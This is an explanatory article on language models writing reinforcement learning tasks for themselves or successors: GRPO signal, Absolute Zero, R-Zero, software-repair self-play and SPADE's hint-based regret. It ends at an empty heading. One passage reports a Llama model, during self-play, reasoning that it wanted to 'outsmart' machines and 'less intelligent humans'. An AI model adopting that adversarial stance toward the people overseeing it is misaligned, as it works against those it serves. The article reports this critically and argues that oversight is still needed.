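# Can language models design the reinforcement learning tasks that train their successors?

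## What a reinforcement learning task consists of and which parts a model could design

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by giving its actions a numerical score based on their results, then adjusting the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use RL after first training the model to predict text. The RL stage requires many tasks that a computer can score. These tasks consist of text and code, and language models write both, which raises the question of whether they could also write the tasks, including those used to train later and better models.

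There are practical reasons to want models to design tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, heard that a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A model that solves every task in a fixed set also has nothing more to learn from them. And if better models wrote better tasks, those tasks could in turn train better models, which is one possible route to recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI, with each improvement making the next one easier or faster).

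The idea of a learner designing its own tasks is older than language models. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a program that searches for a new task together with a change to itself. It accepts the pair only if the old version fails the task and the new version solves it and every earlier one. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) uses two versions of one agent, called Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by carrying out some actions, and Bob has to undo or repeat them. Alice is rewarded for how much longer Bob takes than she did, so she does best by setting the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do.

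### From an attempt to an update

The model in training is the policy, a rule that turns a situation into an action, which here means a piece of text. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as a single long answer to a maths problem, or many steps in which the model runs code, reads the output and tries again. At the end a program gives the rollout a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training software then updates the model's internal numbers (its weights) slightly, so that the words of high-scoring rollouts become more probable and those of low-scoring rollouts less so. The cycle then repeats with new attempts.

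The source of the reward is an important part of a task. Earlier RL for chatbots relied on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models, replaced the reward model with a verification function, a program that checks whether the answer is right. It called this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), though earlier work had used it for mathematics alone. Barber and Denain date the current wave of such training to OpenAI's o1, which was trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Labs have since added tasks such as filing expense reports and building spreadsheets.

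### The parts of a task

A reinforcement learning task runs in an environment, a program that sets up situations, responds to the model's actions and returns a reward. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a word-guessing game, written in about twenty lines of Python, to illustrate the format in which its model writes its own training environments. The game draws a secret five-letter word from a list and tells the model to guess it in six tries. After each guess, it returns one mark per letter: G for the right letter in the right place, Y for a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word, and a dash for a wrong letter. If the secret word is "trace" and the model guesses "spade", the marks are `--G-G`. Five Gs end the game with a reward of 1, and a sixth wrong guess ends it with a reward of 0.

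The word list and the random draw supply the starting situations. The lines that count turns and compute the marks determine how the environment responds. The test for five Gs is the verifier, which decides whether an outcome is correct. Difficulty depends on these parts rather than on a separate line of code, and a longer word list or fewer turns would raise it.

A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a task, has a symbol for each of the first three parts: ρ₀ for the distribution of starting states, T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and R(s, a) for the reward. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds an observation function, because an agent often sees only part of the state, as with the secret word. Difficulty has no symbol because it depends on the particular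 policy as well as the task. Researchers usually measure it by the pass rate, the share of a policy's rollouts that succeed. The same game can have a pass rate of 5% for a small model and 100% for a large one.

Many tasks have almost no rules for how the environment responds to the model's actions. In a sorting task, the model reads a list of numbers and answers once, which ends the episode. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison et al., 2025) defines environments of this type as a text template, a verifier and a program that generates problems, with a whole number that sets the difficulty. For sorting, a higher number means a longer list. *Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang et al., 2026) fits a complete sorting environment into 22 lines of code, which draw the numbers, get the right answer from Python's built-in sorting function, write the prompt and compare the model's answer with the right one.

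Those 22 lines also show how a model could write a task that it cannot reliably do. The code sorts a long list correctly with one call to a library function, while the policy, which is not allowed to run code, has to work through the list in words. Some verifiers do not need a solver. A Sudoku checker only applies the rules to a filled grid. Zeng and colleagues build integration problems backwards. The generator writes a function and differentiates it, and the policy must recover the original.

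The industry uses "task" and "environment" more loosely. A task is usually a prompt plus a grader, and the environment is the software around it. According to Barber and Denain, one copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a code repository often supports just one.

### Why a task with no mixed results teaches nothing

A reward of 1 means little by itself. Success is informative on a task that the policy usually fails, and hardly at all on one that it always passes, so an update rule needs a baseline for comparison. PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network of about the policy's own size to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which has since become the workhorse of RLVR. The policy attempts the same task G times, and the group's average reward is the baseline. An attempt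 with reward r receives the advantage

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes the words of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Other terms in the formula limit how far the policy moves in one step and how far it drifts from a reference model.

If 2 of 8 rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. If all 8 succeed or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The task then contributes nothing to the update, and the computing time for the eight rollouts is wasted.

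*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one task equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct attempts and the average direction that favours the incorrect ones. For k successes in G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G, shown in the last column below.

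| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Multiplier of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

If the pass rate is p, G attempts will all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight attempts, this probability is under 1% at a pass rate of one half and 66% at a pass rate of 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. At G = 8, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and at G = 64, 17% still would give none. The model had solved about 11% of the problems either every time or never in 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick treat these as giving no signal at any group size, which is slightly too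 strong, since a problem with 64 failures may still have a small chance of success. In a simulated training run that represented each problem by a single adjustable number, the share of groups with no signal rose toward 100% as the problems became easy.

One remedy, used by a GRPO variant named DAPO, is to discard the unanimous groups and sample replacements. This keeps the updates useful, but the discarded rollouts still use computing time, and in the same simulation DAPO drew 3.5 times as many samples. Starting with tasks of the right difficulty takes less computing, but the right difficulty changes as the policy improves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once a task's pass rate reaches around 70%, it may be time to replace it with a harder one.

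Zeng and colleagues tested a rule that starts each environment at difficulty 0, adds a level whenever the policy gets 90% of the hardest current problems right, and gradually drops the easiest levels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and on multiplication, with this rule and with fixed ranges of difficulty. On a narrow, easy range, the share of problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others fell to zero, and learning stopped. On a very wide range, learning continued, but only a small fraction of the problems was useful at any moment. The rule kept the largest share of problems useful.

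They also continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose scores had levelled off after training on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points, while about 1,100 GPU-hours on 400 new environments whose difficulty changed during training raised it by 3.37 points. The new environments differed from the old problems in both content and difficulty schedule, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. It does show that the model could still learn after the original problems had stopped helping much.

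### How much of this a model could design

Moving the difficulty up a level takes only a few lines of code and no language model. People supplied everything else in those 400 environments. When Zeng and colleagues trained on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each larger collection gave better results on 50 environments outside the training set, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems. New kinds of task were the bottleneck. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues tried to get frontier models to write environments and found the quality hard to maintain without people, because prompts had to be unambiguous, generators had to produce valid and varied problems, and verifiers had to handle unexpected answers.

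A model can take over different amounts of this work. In the smallest role, it chooses which problems from a fixed pool the policy sees and in what order. This produces a curriculum but no new problems, so learning still stops once the policy has exhausted the pool.

At the next step, the model writes the problems and a fixed verifier checks the answers. Schröder (2026), in *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments*, had a 4-billion-parameter model write short Lua programs. The task was to predict what each program prints, and a Lua interpreter supplied the true answer. A program stayed in the training set only if the model got at least one of four predictions wrong, which removed problems that were already easy for it. Over four rounds, accuracy on a separate examination rose from 5.05% to 13.24%. Schröder trained the model to imitate the verified answers instead of using RL, but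 as in an RL task of this kind, the model supplied the starting situations and did not decide which answers were correct.

Having a model write the verifier is riskier. The policy learns from the score alone, so a verifier that accepts wrong answers trains the policy to give them. In a second experiment by Schröder, on editing files with the text editor Vim, a larger model wrote the requests, the starting files and the reference solutions. The files were compared mechanically, but the model's reference solutions determined what the finished files should contain.

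A model could go further and design the whole environment, writing one program that contains the starting situations, the rules for how it responds and the verifier. The systems built by Shi and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues both do this. Shi and colleagues' system creates puzzles that take a single answer, while Liu and colleagues' system also creates games and tool-use tasks that run over many turns.

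The largest decision is which abilities to train. In every example so far, people made that decision by choosing mathematics, Lua or file editing. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, come closer to letting a model make this decision. They used RL to train Qwen3.8-27B to propose improvements to other language models. Testing one proposal can require a full training run, so the reward during training came from a frozen model that used records of earlier experiments to predict each proposal's benefit. When the researchers carried out proposals on new tasks, the trained model's proposals did better than those of OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. People still chose the eight development settings in which this took place.

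### Two meanings of "successor"

A successor can be the same model after a weight update. Shi et al. and Liu et al. each use one set of weights as both task-writer and learner. The model writes an environment and attempts problems from it, and the update changes the weights used for both. The task-writer and the learner therefore improve or deteriorate together, and a task's effect on the policy appears within the same training run.

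A successor can also be a separate, new-generation model that trains on tasks an earlier model wrote. The designer's weights then don't change, and the quality of its tasks becomes clear only after someone trains and tests the new model. Schröder's Lua experiment falls between the two cases. The best model so far writes the programs, but each round trains a new set of added weights on top of the original model, and the resulting model takes over as the writer only if it passes a fixed test.

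For recursive self-improvement, it also matters how strong the designer is relative to the learner. In Schröder's Vim experiment, the learner's success rate on hand-written test tasks rose from zero to as much as 3.5%. The larger model that wrote its practice tasks and most of the solutions scored 62.25% on the same test. Teaching a weaker model is useful, but it is poor evidence that a model can design tasks that make a successor stronger than the model that designed them.

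## Models that write problems and learn by solving them

A model that learns from its own tasks has no stronger model to learn from, so any improvement has to come from the practice and from whatever checks the answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known early example, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), which trains one language model in two roles. The model writes short programming puzzles as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. Training in which a model both sets the tasks and attempts them is called self-play.

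### How Absolute Zero Reasoner works

Every AZR task starts from a triplet (p, i, o), where p is a Python program, i is an input and o = p(i) is the output. Hiding one part of the triplet produces one of three types of task:

- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input. Any input that produces the right output counts, because there may be several.
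- **Induction:** the solver sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program. The program must also give the right outputs for pairs that the solver has not seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and an input, and a Python executor runs the program to compute the output. For induction, the proposer receives an earlier program and writes ten new inputs and the description, and the executor computes the outputs. As with Schröder's Lua programs, the model doesn't need to supply the answers.

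A new program must pass a few checks before it goes to the solver. It has to run without errors, return a value, and avoid forbidden modules, such as those that produce random numbers or read the clock. The executor also runs it twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, because the solver's answer has to be checked against a fixed one.

Valid triplets go into a buffer of past tasks. When the proposer writes a new deduction or abduction task, its prompt includes six tasks from the buffer and an instruction to write something different. The buffer began with one program, the identity function, which returns its input. Before training started, the model used this seed to write a first set of tasks.

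To measure difficulty, the solver attempts each new task eight times. If s is the resulting pass rate, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

The proposer earns 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times, and nothing for one that it always or never solves. The proposer therefore earns most from tasks that the solver almost always fails, whereas a GRPO update is largest at a pass rate of one half. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. The reward for a badly formatted answer or an invalid task is −1. Other systems reward their proposers differently.

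Rewards from both roles then update the same weights. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same task, but AZR compares it with the average for the same role and task type across the batch. Two roles and three task types give six averages. Because the averages are separate, a proposer's reward of 0.3, for example, isn't treated as low just because solvers tend to score higher.

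### One task from start to finish

In an abduction task from Zhao and colleagues, the model wrote a function that takes a list of numbers and a target. The function adds up the list and records each running total. It then looks for two totals that differ by the target and returns the earlier one. The executor ran the function on the proposer's input and got 1.

The solver saw the function and the output, but not the input. It first tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1. The running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2, so this failed. After several more tries it reached [2, −1, 1] with a target of 1. The totals are now 2, 1 and 2. The third exceeds the second by 1, so the function returns the second total, which is 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the output matched and the answer counted as correct. (A simpler answer, [1, 1] with a target of 1, would also have worked.)

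If two of the eight attempts used to measure difficulty had succeeded, the proposer would have earned 0.75 for this task. The triplet stays in the buffer. It can serve as an example in a later prompt, or its program can be used to create an induction task.

Running the code guarantees that the stored output is correct, but not that the puzzle matches the proposer's plan. In another published example, the plan was a puzzle about rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list, but the function the model wrote uses only the list's length, so any list of 20 items is a correct answer.

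### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks, none of which consisted of AZR's own task types. The overall score is the mean of the coding and maths averages. For the code-specialised Qwen2.5 models, it rose by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Most of the gain was in maths. The 14-billion-parameter model's maths average rose from 20.2 to 43.0, while its coding average rose only from 60.0 to 63.6.

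The comparison with models trained on human-collected questions drew the most attention. The 7-billion-parameter coder scored 50.4, while the best of those models, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 maths and science questions. But the two had different starting points, and most of the comparison models had trained on either maths or code alone, which puts them at a disadvantage in a combined average. Several maths specialists beat AZR at maths. The table compares models with the same starting point. AceCoder trained on 22,000 coding problems and SimpleRL-Zoo on 8,500 maths problems.

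| Starting model | Before | After AZR | Best comparison model trained on human-curated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 (AceCoder) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | none |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 (Open-Reasoner-Zero) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 (SimpleRL-Zoo) |

AZR did clearly better than training on human-curated data from one starting point and slightly worse from two. That is a strong result for a method that used no collected questions, but it is stronger evidence that AZR matches human-curated data than that AZR beats it. The result also doesn't show whether the training added new abilities or made existing ones more reliable.

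Zhao and colleagues also tested the general 7-billion-parameter model without training the proposer, so the model still wrote tasks but got no reward for writing good ones. The score fell from 46.8 to 45.4, compared with a fall to 43.8 when they left past tasks out of the prompt and to 43.3 when they trained on deduction alone. Task variety, which came partly from human choices, seems to have mattered more than learning to write tasks of the right difficulty.

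### What people still supplied

The "zero" in the name means zero collected questions and answers. The starting models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code. People also chose the three task types, built the executor and its checks, and wrote the reward formula. They prompted the proposer to write puzzles that need many steps of reasoning, and suggested ingredients such as trees, graphs, recursion and dynamic programming. The model decided which program to write within those limits.

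Zhao and colleagues also reported some worrying reasoning from the Llama version. At training step 132, while planning a new task, it wrote that it wanted to make an absurdly convoluted function to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and argued that self-improving systems of this kind still need oversight. The prompt had asked for a hard puzzle to put to a "test subject", so the passage may be little more than an exaggerated version of the instructions. Still, it shows that training on self-made tasks can produce reasoning that nobody asked for, in text that people would rarely read during a normal run.

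### Doing without the executor

AZR's method only works for tasks whose answers come from running code. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that limit with *R-Zero*, a system that writes maths problems in words and has no outside source of correct answers. It also splits the roles between a Challenger and a Solver, which start as copies of the same model but then have separate weights.

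In each round, the Challenger first trains for five steps while the Solver's weights stay fixed. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers to a question agree with the most common one, and it loses reward for questions that resemble others in the batch. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the official one, even if it is wrong. Finally, the Solver trains for 15 steps on the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers agree.

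Qwen3 models trained with R-Zero made most of their gains in the first round. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.58 to 48.06 in that round, and two more rounds only brought it to 49.07. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 49.18 to 53.39 and then to 54.69. Two models from another family, OctoThinker, gained less but improved more evenly. The 3-billion-parameter version rose by 1.1 points in the first round and by another 1.6 in the next two. Longer training eventually made R-Zero's models worse.

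Training the Challenger helped more here than training the proposer did in AZR. The 4-billion-parameter Solver scored 44.36 with questions from an untrained Challenger and 48.06 with questions from a trained one. The gap was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter Solver, which scored 51.87 and 53.39. Huang and colleagues also tried using one set of weights for both roles, as in AZR. That version scored 47.31 after the first round and then declined.

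Later systems kept the loop but again used information from outside the model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the Challenger a few human-written examples and adds human-written questions of medium difficulty to the Solver's training. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the loop to agents that answer questions by searching. Its proposer writes questions that take different numbers of search steps to answer, and an external search engine supplies the information.

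### Breaking and repairing real software

A model that learns only by using a Python executor is also limited in what it can learn. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, imagine a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter. That person could learn every detail of the language, but not the knowledge that programmers have built into real software, because the rules of Python don't contain it. Their system, Self-play SWE-RL, therefore starts from existing code repositories.

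A single 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta both writes the problems and solves them. To write a problem, it explores a repository, works out how to run the tests, introduces a bug, and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug. To solve a problem, it is given the broken code and the change that would reverse the weakening of the tests, which specifies what the repaired code must do. It succeeds if all the relevant tests pass.

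The checks on a new task are much more elaborate than AZR's. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, some must fail once the bug is in place, and the weakened tests must hide at least part of the failure. If the bug changes several files, the software restores each file separately and checks that doing so makes at least one failing test pass. This removes changes unrelated to the bug. To prevent cheating, the system deletes the version history before a repair attempt and restores the original test files before grading.

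A solver's failed repair can become a new task, because it leaves the code broken in a different way, often closer to how a programmer would break it by accident. Wei and colleagues give some of these failures back to the solver as "higher-order" bugs, but stop after one round because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues also trained the same starting model using issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. They kept the repositories and settings the same, so their comparison with human data is cleaner than AZR's. The self-play model stayed ahead throughout training, even though the benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language and it had seen no such descriptions during self-play.

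The repositories contain a lot of human work, however. The model finds and uses the tests that decide whether a repair is correct, but those tests must already exist in the original repository. People also had to tell the model what kinds of bug to make. When the prompt simply asked for bugs, the model tended to change a single line, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned little. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better. The best results came from mixing this with a second instruction, to undo selected changes from the project's history, which brought back problems that programmers had once solved.

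Two other experiments help explain the gains. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs worked less well than producing new ones, so it helped to have tasks that changed with the model. But rewarding the bug-writer according to how often the solver succeeded worked about as well as rewarding it for any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single, noisy success rate contains too little information about what made a bug hard. AZR likewise lost little without proposer training, but R-Zero lost more, so the pattern is not general.

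### When harder stops meaning better

A test can show that a program has a bug, but not whether the bug would occur in practice. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences on a smaller scale in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. A 7-billion-parameter model edited correct Python functions until they failed their tests, and then repaired them. To evaluate the model, they prepared 127 other programming tasks, each with four faulty versions: one that people broke on purpose, one that a language model got wrong and people then edited, and two with unedited mistakes by language models.

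Self-play improved both the generator and the fixer when they were measured against each other. The bugs became harder for a frozen version of the fixer, and the fixer became better at repairing bugs from a frozen version of the generator. On the examination, however, the repair rate rose early in training and then fell, especially for bugs that people had written or edited. The overall rate was 25.8% before training and 29.1% after self-play. The model had become good at repairing the generated bugs, but these were becoming less like the bugs it would meet elsewhere.

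To remedy this, Choi and colleagues used 900 reference bugs from the same four kinds of source, made for separate training tasks. The generator earned extra reward when its edits resembled these bugs, as measured using a separate model that turns code into numerical vectors. The fixer also practised on the reference bugs directly. Together, these changes raised the repair rate to 36.1%. The similarity reward alone gave 30.9% and direct practice alone gave 29.5%, so neither accounts for the full gain by itself.

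Nearly all of the extra improvement over plain self-play was on bugs that involved a language model. The success rate on mistakes by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 8.7% to 21.3%, while the rate on purely human bugs rose from 63.7% to 65.0%, a gain of fewer than two of the 127 tasks. When the reference set contained only human bugs, the success rate on human bugs reached 67.5%. Choi and colleagues found some benefit from as few as 50 examples. A small amount of outside data can thus steer self-play toward the kind of data people supply.

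### Why board games are easier

This sort of drift doesn't arise in Go. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system from 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by playing against itself, given only the rules. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, and they also define the skill that matters. An opponent that is harder to beat is a better Go player, however strange its moves look, so learning to beat it is progress. By contrast, a bug may be harder to repair only because it is odd. Self-play in Go also needs no proposer, since the opponent's moves create the difficult positions and the opponent improves along with the learner.

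*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied this simpler arrangement to language models to test whether practice at games would improve their reasoning in general. One model played both sides of TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker (a very small version of poker) and a negotiation game, writing out its reasoning before each move. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1, with 0 for a draw.

Learning by playing games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, from 34.0 to 44.5. Kuhn Poker alone raised it to 43.4. When the same model instead learned to imitate 25,000 games played by a much larger model, it reached 39.7. A Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions gained only 2.0 points. Liu and colleagues think that the games teach habits that are also useful in maths, such as working through cases and calculating expected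 values. But a simple poker game probably doesn't teach much mathematics, and a gain this large could also mean that the model could already solve many of the problems and became more consistent at doing so.

Training could go wrong even with rules to decide the winner. The first player has an advantage in TicTacToe, and the players in Kuhn Poker have different information, so the same reward can mean different things for the two sides. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate average reward for each side of each game and compares results with that average. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps, producing empty thoughts before its moves.

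The game also limits how long the difficulty can keep rising. Go is complex enough to reward better play far beyond human level, but two perfect TicTacToe players always draw, and there is nothing left to learn once every game ends in a draw.

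## How the task-writing model is rewarded

A proposer trained by reinforcement learning needs a reward. Ideally, the reward would measure how much the solver learns from a task. Measuring this requires training the solver on the task and testing it afterwards, so most systems instead use the solver's pass rate, which takes less compute to measure.

### Rewards based on the pass rate

A task with a pass rate of 0 or 1 gives GRPO nothing to learn from, and Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, prove that most existing methods have the same limitation. The pass-rate rules therefore favour tasks somewhere in between, but they differ on where the best point lies. With p for the pass rate, three choices are:

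- 1 − p, with no reward at p = 0. This is Absolute Zero's rule, which favours very hard tasks.
- p(1 − p), which peaks at one half. This is the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It is also half the chance that two attempts at the task have different results.
- exp(−(p − 0.3)² / 2σ²), a bell curve centred on 0.3. Shi and colleagues use it in EvoEnv, their system for writing whole environments.

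*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), an earlier version of the *LILO* paper, shows theoretically that prioritising tasks by p(1 − p), which it calls learnability, maximises the expected improvement of the policy. In its experiments, training this way matched the performance of ordinary training in a third as many steps. Those experiments selected questions from existing datasets, but the same score can also serve as a proposer's reward.

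Shi and colleagues chose a lower target because tasks that the solver gets right about half the time soon become too easy. To estimate p, EvoEnv draws eight problems from a new environment and has the solver answer each one once. Environments with no successes or no failures can't enter the training pool. The bell curve is only part of the proposer's reward, which also includes penalties for broken code and a bonus for novelty.

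The table shows the reward a proposer would receive for each of six tasks. The width of the bell curve, σ, is set to 0.2 as an example. The numbers are comparable within a column but not between columns.

| Pass rate p | 1 − p, with an exact pass rate | 1 − p, average with eight attempts | p(1 − p) | Bell curve centred on 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 (barred from training) |
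| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 (barred from training) |

The number of attempts used to measure a task's pass rate affects which tasks earn the proposer the most reward under Absolute Zero's rule, even though it doesn't appear in the rule. A very hard task often produces no successes in eight attempts and then earns nothing, so the average reward for a task with pass rate p is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is highest at a pass rate of about 0.26, close to EvoEnv's target. With 32 attempts, it would be highest at about 0.11.

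### Why a coin flip scores well

Suppose a proposer writes an environment that flips a virtual coin and asks the solver to guess the result. The pass rate is 0.5, so the task earns the highest possible reward under p(1 − p) and a good one under the other two rules. GRPO also produces updates from the mixed results. But the solver cannot guess better than chance, so the updates push it in random directions that cancel out on average.

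Absolute Zero's check for repeatable outputs would reject a literal coin flip, but not necessarily a question that leaves out an important fact and so has two plausible answers. Such a question can pass because its stored answer never changes. The solver may guess that answer half the time, but it can learn only the answer to that one question. Liu and colleagues instruct the proposer in SPADE to write tasks on which random guessing succeeds less than 1% of the time, which would exclude two-way guesses if the model follows the instruction.

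### Regret

Regret avoids this problem by measuring how far the solver's return (its total reward in an environment) falls below the best return possible there. Nobody can do better than 0.5 on the coin flip, so its regret is zero. Regret is also zero for an impossible task, where the best return is zero, and for a task that the solver has mastered.

The best achievable return is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimated it with a second learner. Their method, PAIRED, trains a protagonist, an antagonist and a designer that builds environments for both. The designer's reward is

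regret(e) ≈ (antagonist's return in e) − (protagonist's return in e).

In PAIRED, the designer gets the most reward for environments that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If it were rewarded only for the protagonist's failures, it could build environments with no solution, but these bring no reward in PAIRED because the antagonist fails too. Once the protagonist has learned to solve the simple environments, the designer has to build more complex ones.

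Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random environments and with designers rewarded only for making the learner fail. Agents trained with PAIRED learned more complex behaviour and did better in difficult, unfamiliar environments. But the regret estimate depends on the antagonist. If neither learner can solve a solvable task, the measured regret is zero and the designer earns no reward for it.

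### Using a hint instead of a second learner

SPADE replaces the antagonist with the solver itself, given extra help. After writing an environment e, the model writes a hint h of a few sentences. The solver then plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the estimated regret is

r(e) = (average return with h) − (average return without h).

A large gap means that the solver can succeed with a hint but not yet reliably without one. A small gap means either that the solver has mastered the environment or that even the hint isn't enough. The following invented examples all have a pass rate of 0.5 without a hint, so a rule based only on pass rate would score them equally.

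| Task and hint | Pass rate without hint | Pass rate with hint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip; the hint explains that the coin is fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logic puzzle; the hint suggests a useful first step | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Coin flip; the hint reveals the result | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Logic puzzle; the hint suggests a wrong approach | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The gap correctly separates the first two tasks but fails on the others. A hint that reveals the answer makes a worthless task look better than a useful one, and a misleading hint makes a useful task look worthless.

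SPADE's instructions forbid hints that state the exact answer, but a hint can come close to doing so. In one published example, the average return rose from 0.00 to 1.00 because the hint gave the solver almost the whole pattern of measurements it needed to make. In another, a hint that only narrowed the search range raised the return from 0.30 to 0.65. The 0.35 gap in the second example may be a better sign that the solver has something to learn than the 1.00 gap in the first.

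Misleading hints were a problem for smaller models. The average gap fell below zero for long stretches of training with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and only the 30-billion-parameter model kept it positive. SPADE replaces negative gaps with zero, so many environments would have received the same regret score during those stretches. The smaller models still improved, which suggests that much of their gain came from other parts of the system.

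Liu and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of the game, the solver ends up playing every valid environment as well as is possible without hints. The proof assumes that a hint always raises the solver's return to exactly the best possible without one. A hint that reveals the result of a coin flip violates this assumption, because it raises the return to 1 when the best possible without it is 0.5. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the method produces the best order of tasks in practice.

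### How much the hint gap helped

SPADE's reward gives the hint gap a weight of 0.4 and a difficulty term a weight of 0.6. The difficulty term is highest when the pass rate is between 0.4 and 0.6, and it decreases the further the rate falls outside that band. This term controls the difficulty, and the hint gap raises the reward for the more teachable environments within the band.

This brings back part of the coin-flip problem. A coin flip with a harmless hint gets 0.6 out of 1 from the band alone. An environment that the solver never beats alone but always beats with a hint gets at most 0.4 from regret, plus whatever the band gives for a pass rate of zero. The combined reward is still higher for a teachable task than for a coin flip with the same pass rate.

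Liu and colleagues compared the combined reward with a moving-average signal that needs no hints. For each skill, such as logical deduction, this signal keeps a slowly changing average of the solver's returns. The further an environment's return is from that average, in either direction, the higher its reward. If the average is 0.5, environments that the solver always passes or always fails get the highest score, and those it passes half the time get the lowest.

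The untrained 30-billion-parameter model averaged 50.2 on eight benchmarks in maths, science, coding and reasoning. Using the best checkpoint from each run, training with the regret blend raised this to 58.3, compared with 55.9 for the moving-average signal. The blend was clearly better, but the moving-average signal still produced about 70% of the blend's gain despite an obvious flaw. The comparison doesn't show how much of the blend's advantage came from the hint gap and how much from the difficulty band.

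The hints added a moderate amount of computing. In the game environments used for this comparison, the solver already played each environment 64 times for its own training, so the 16 games with a hint increased the number of games by a quarter.

### Rewarding the student's measured progress

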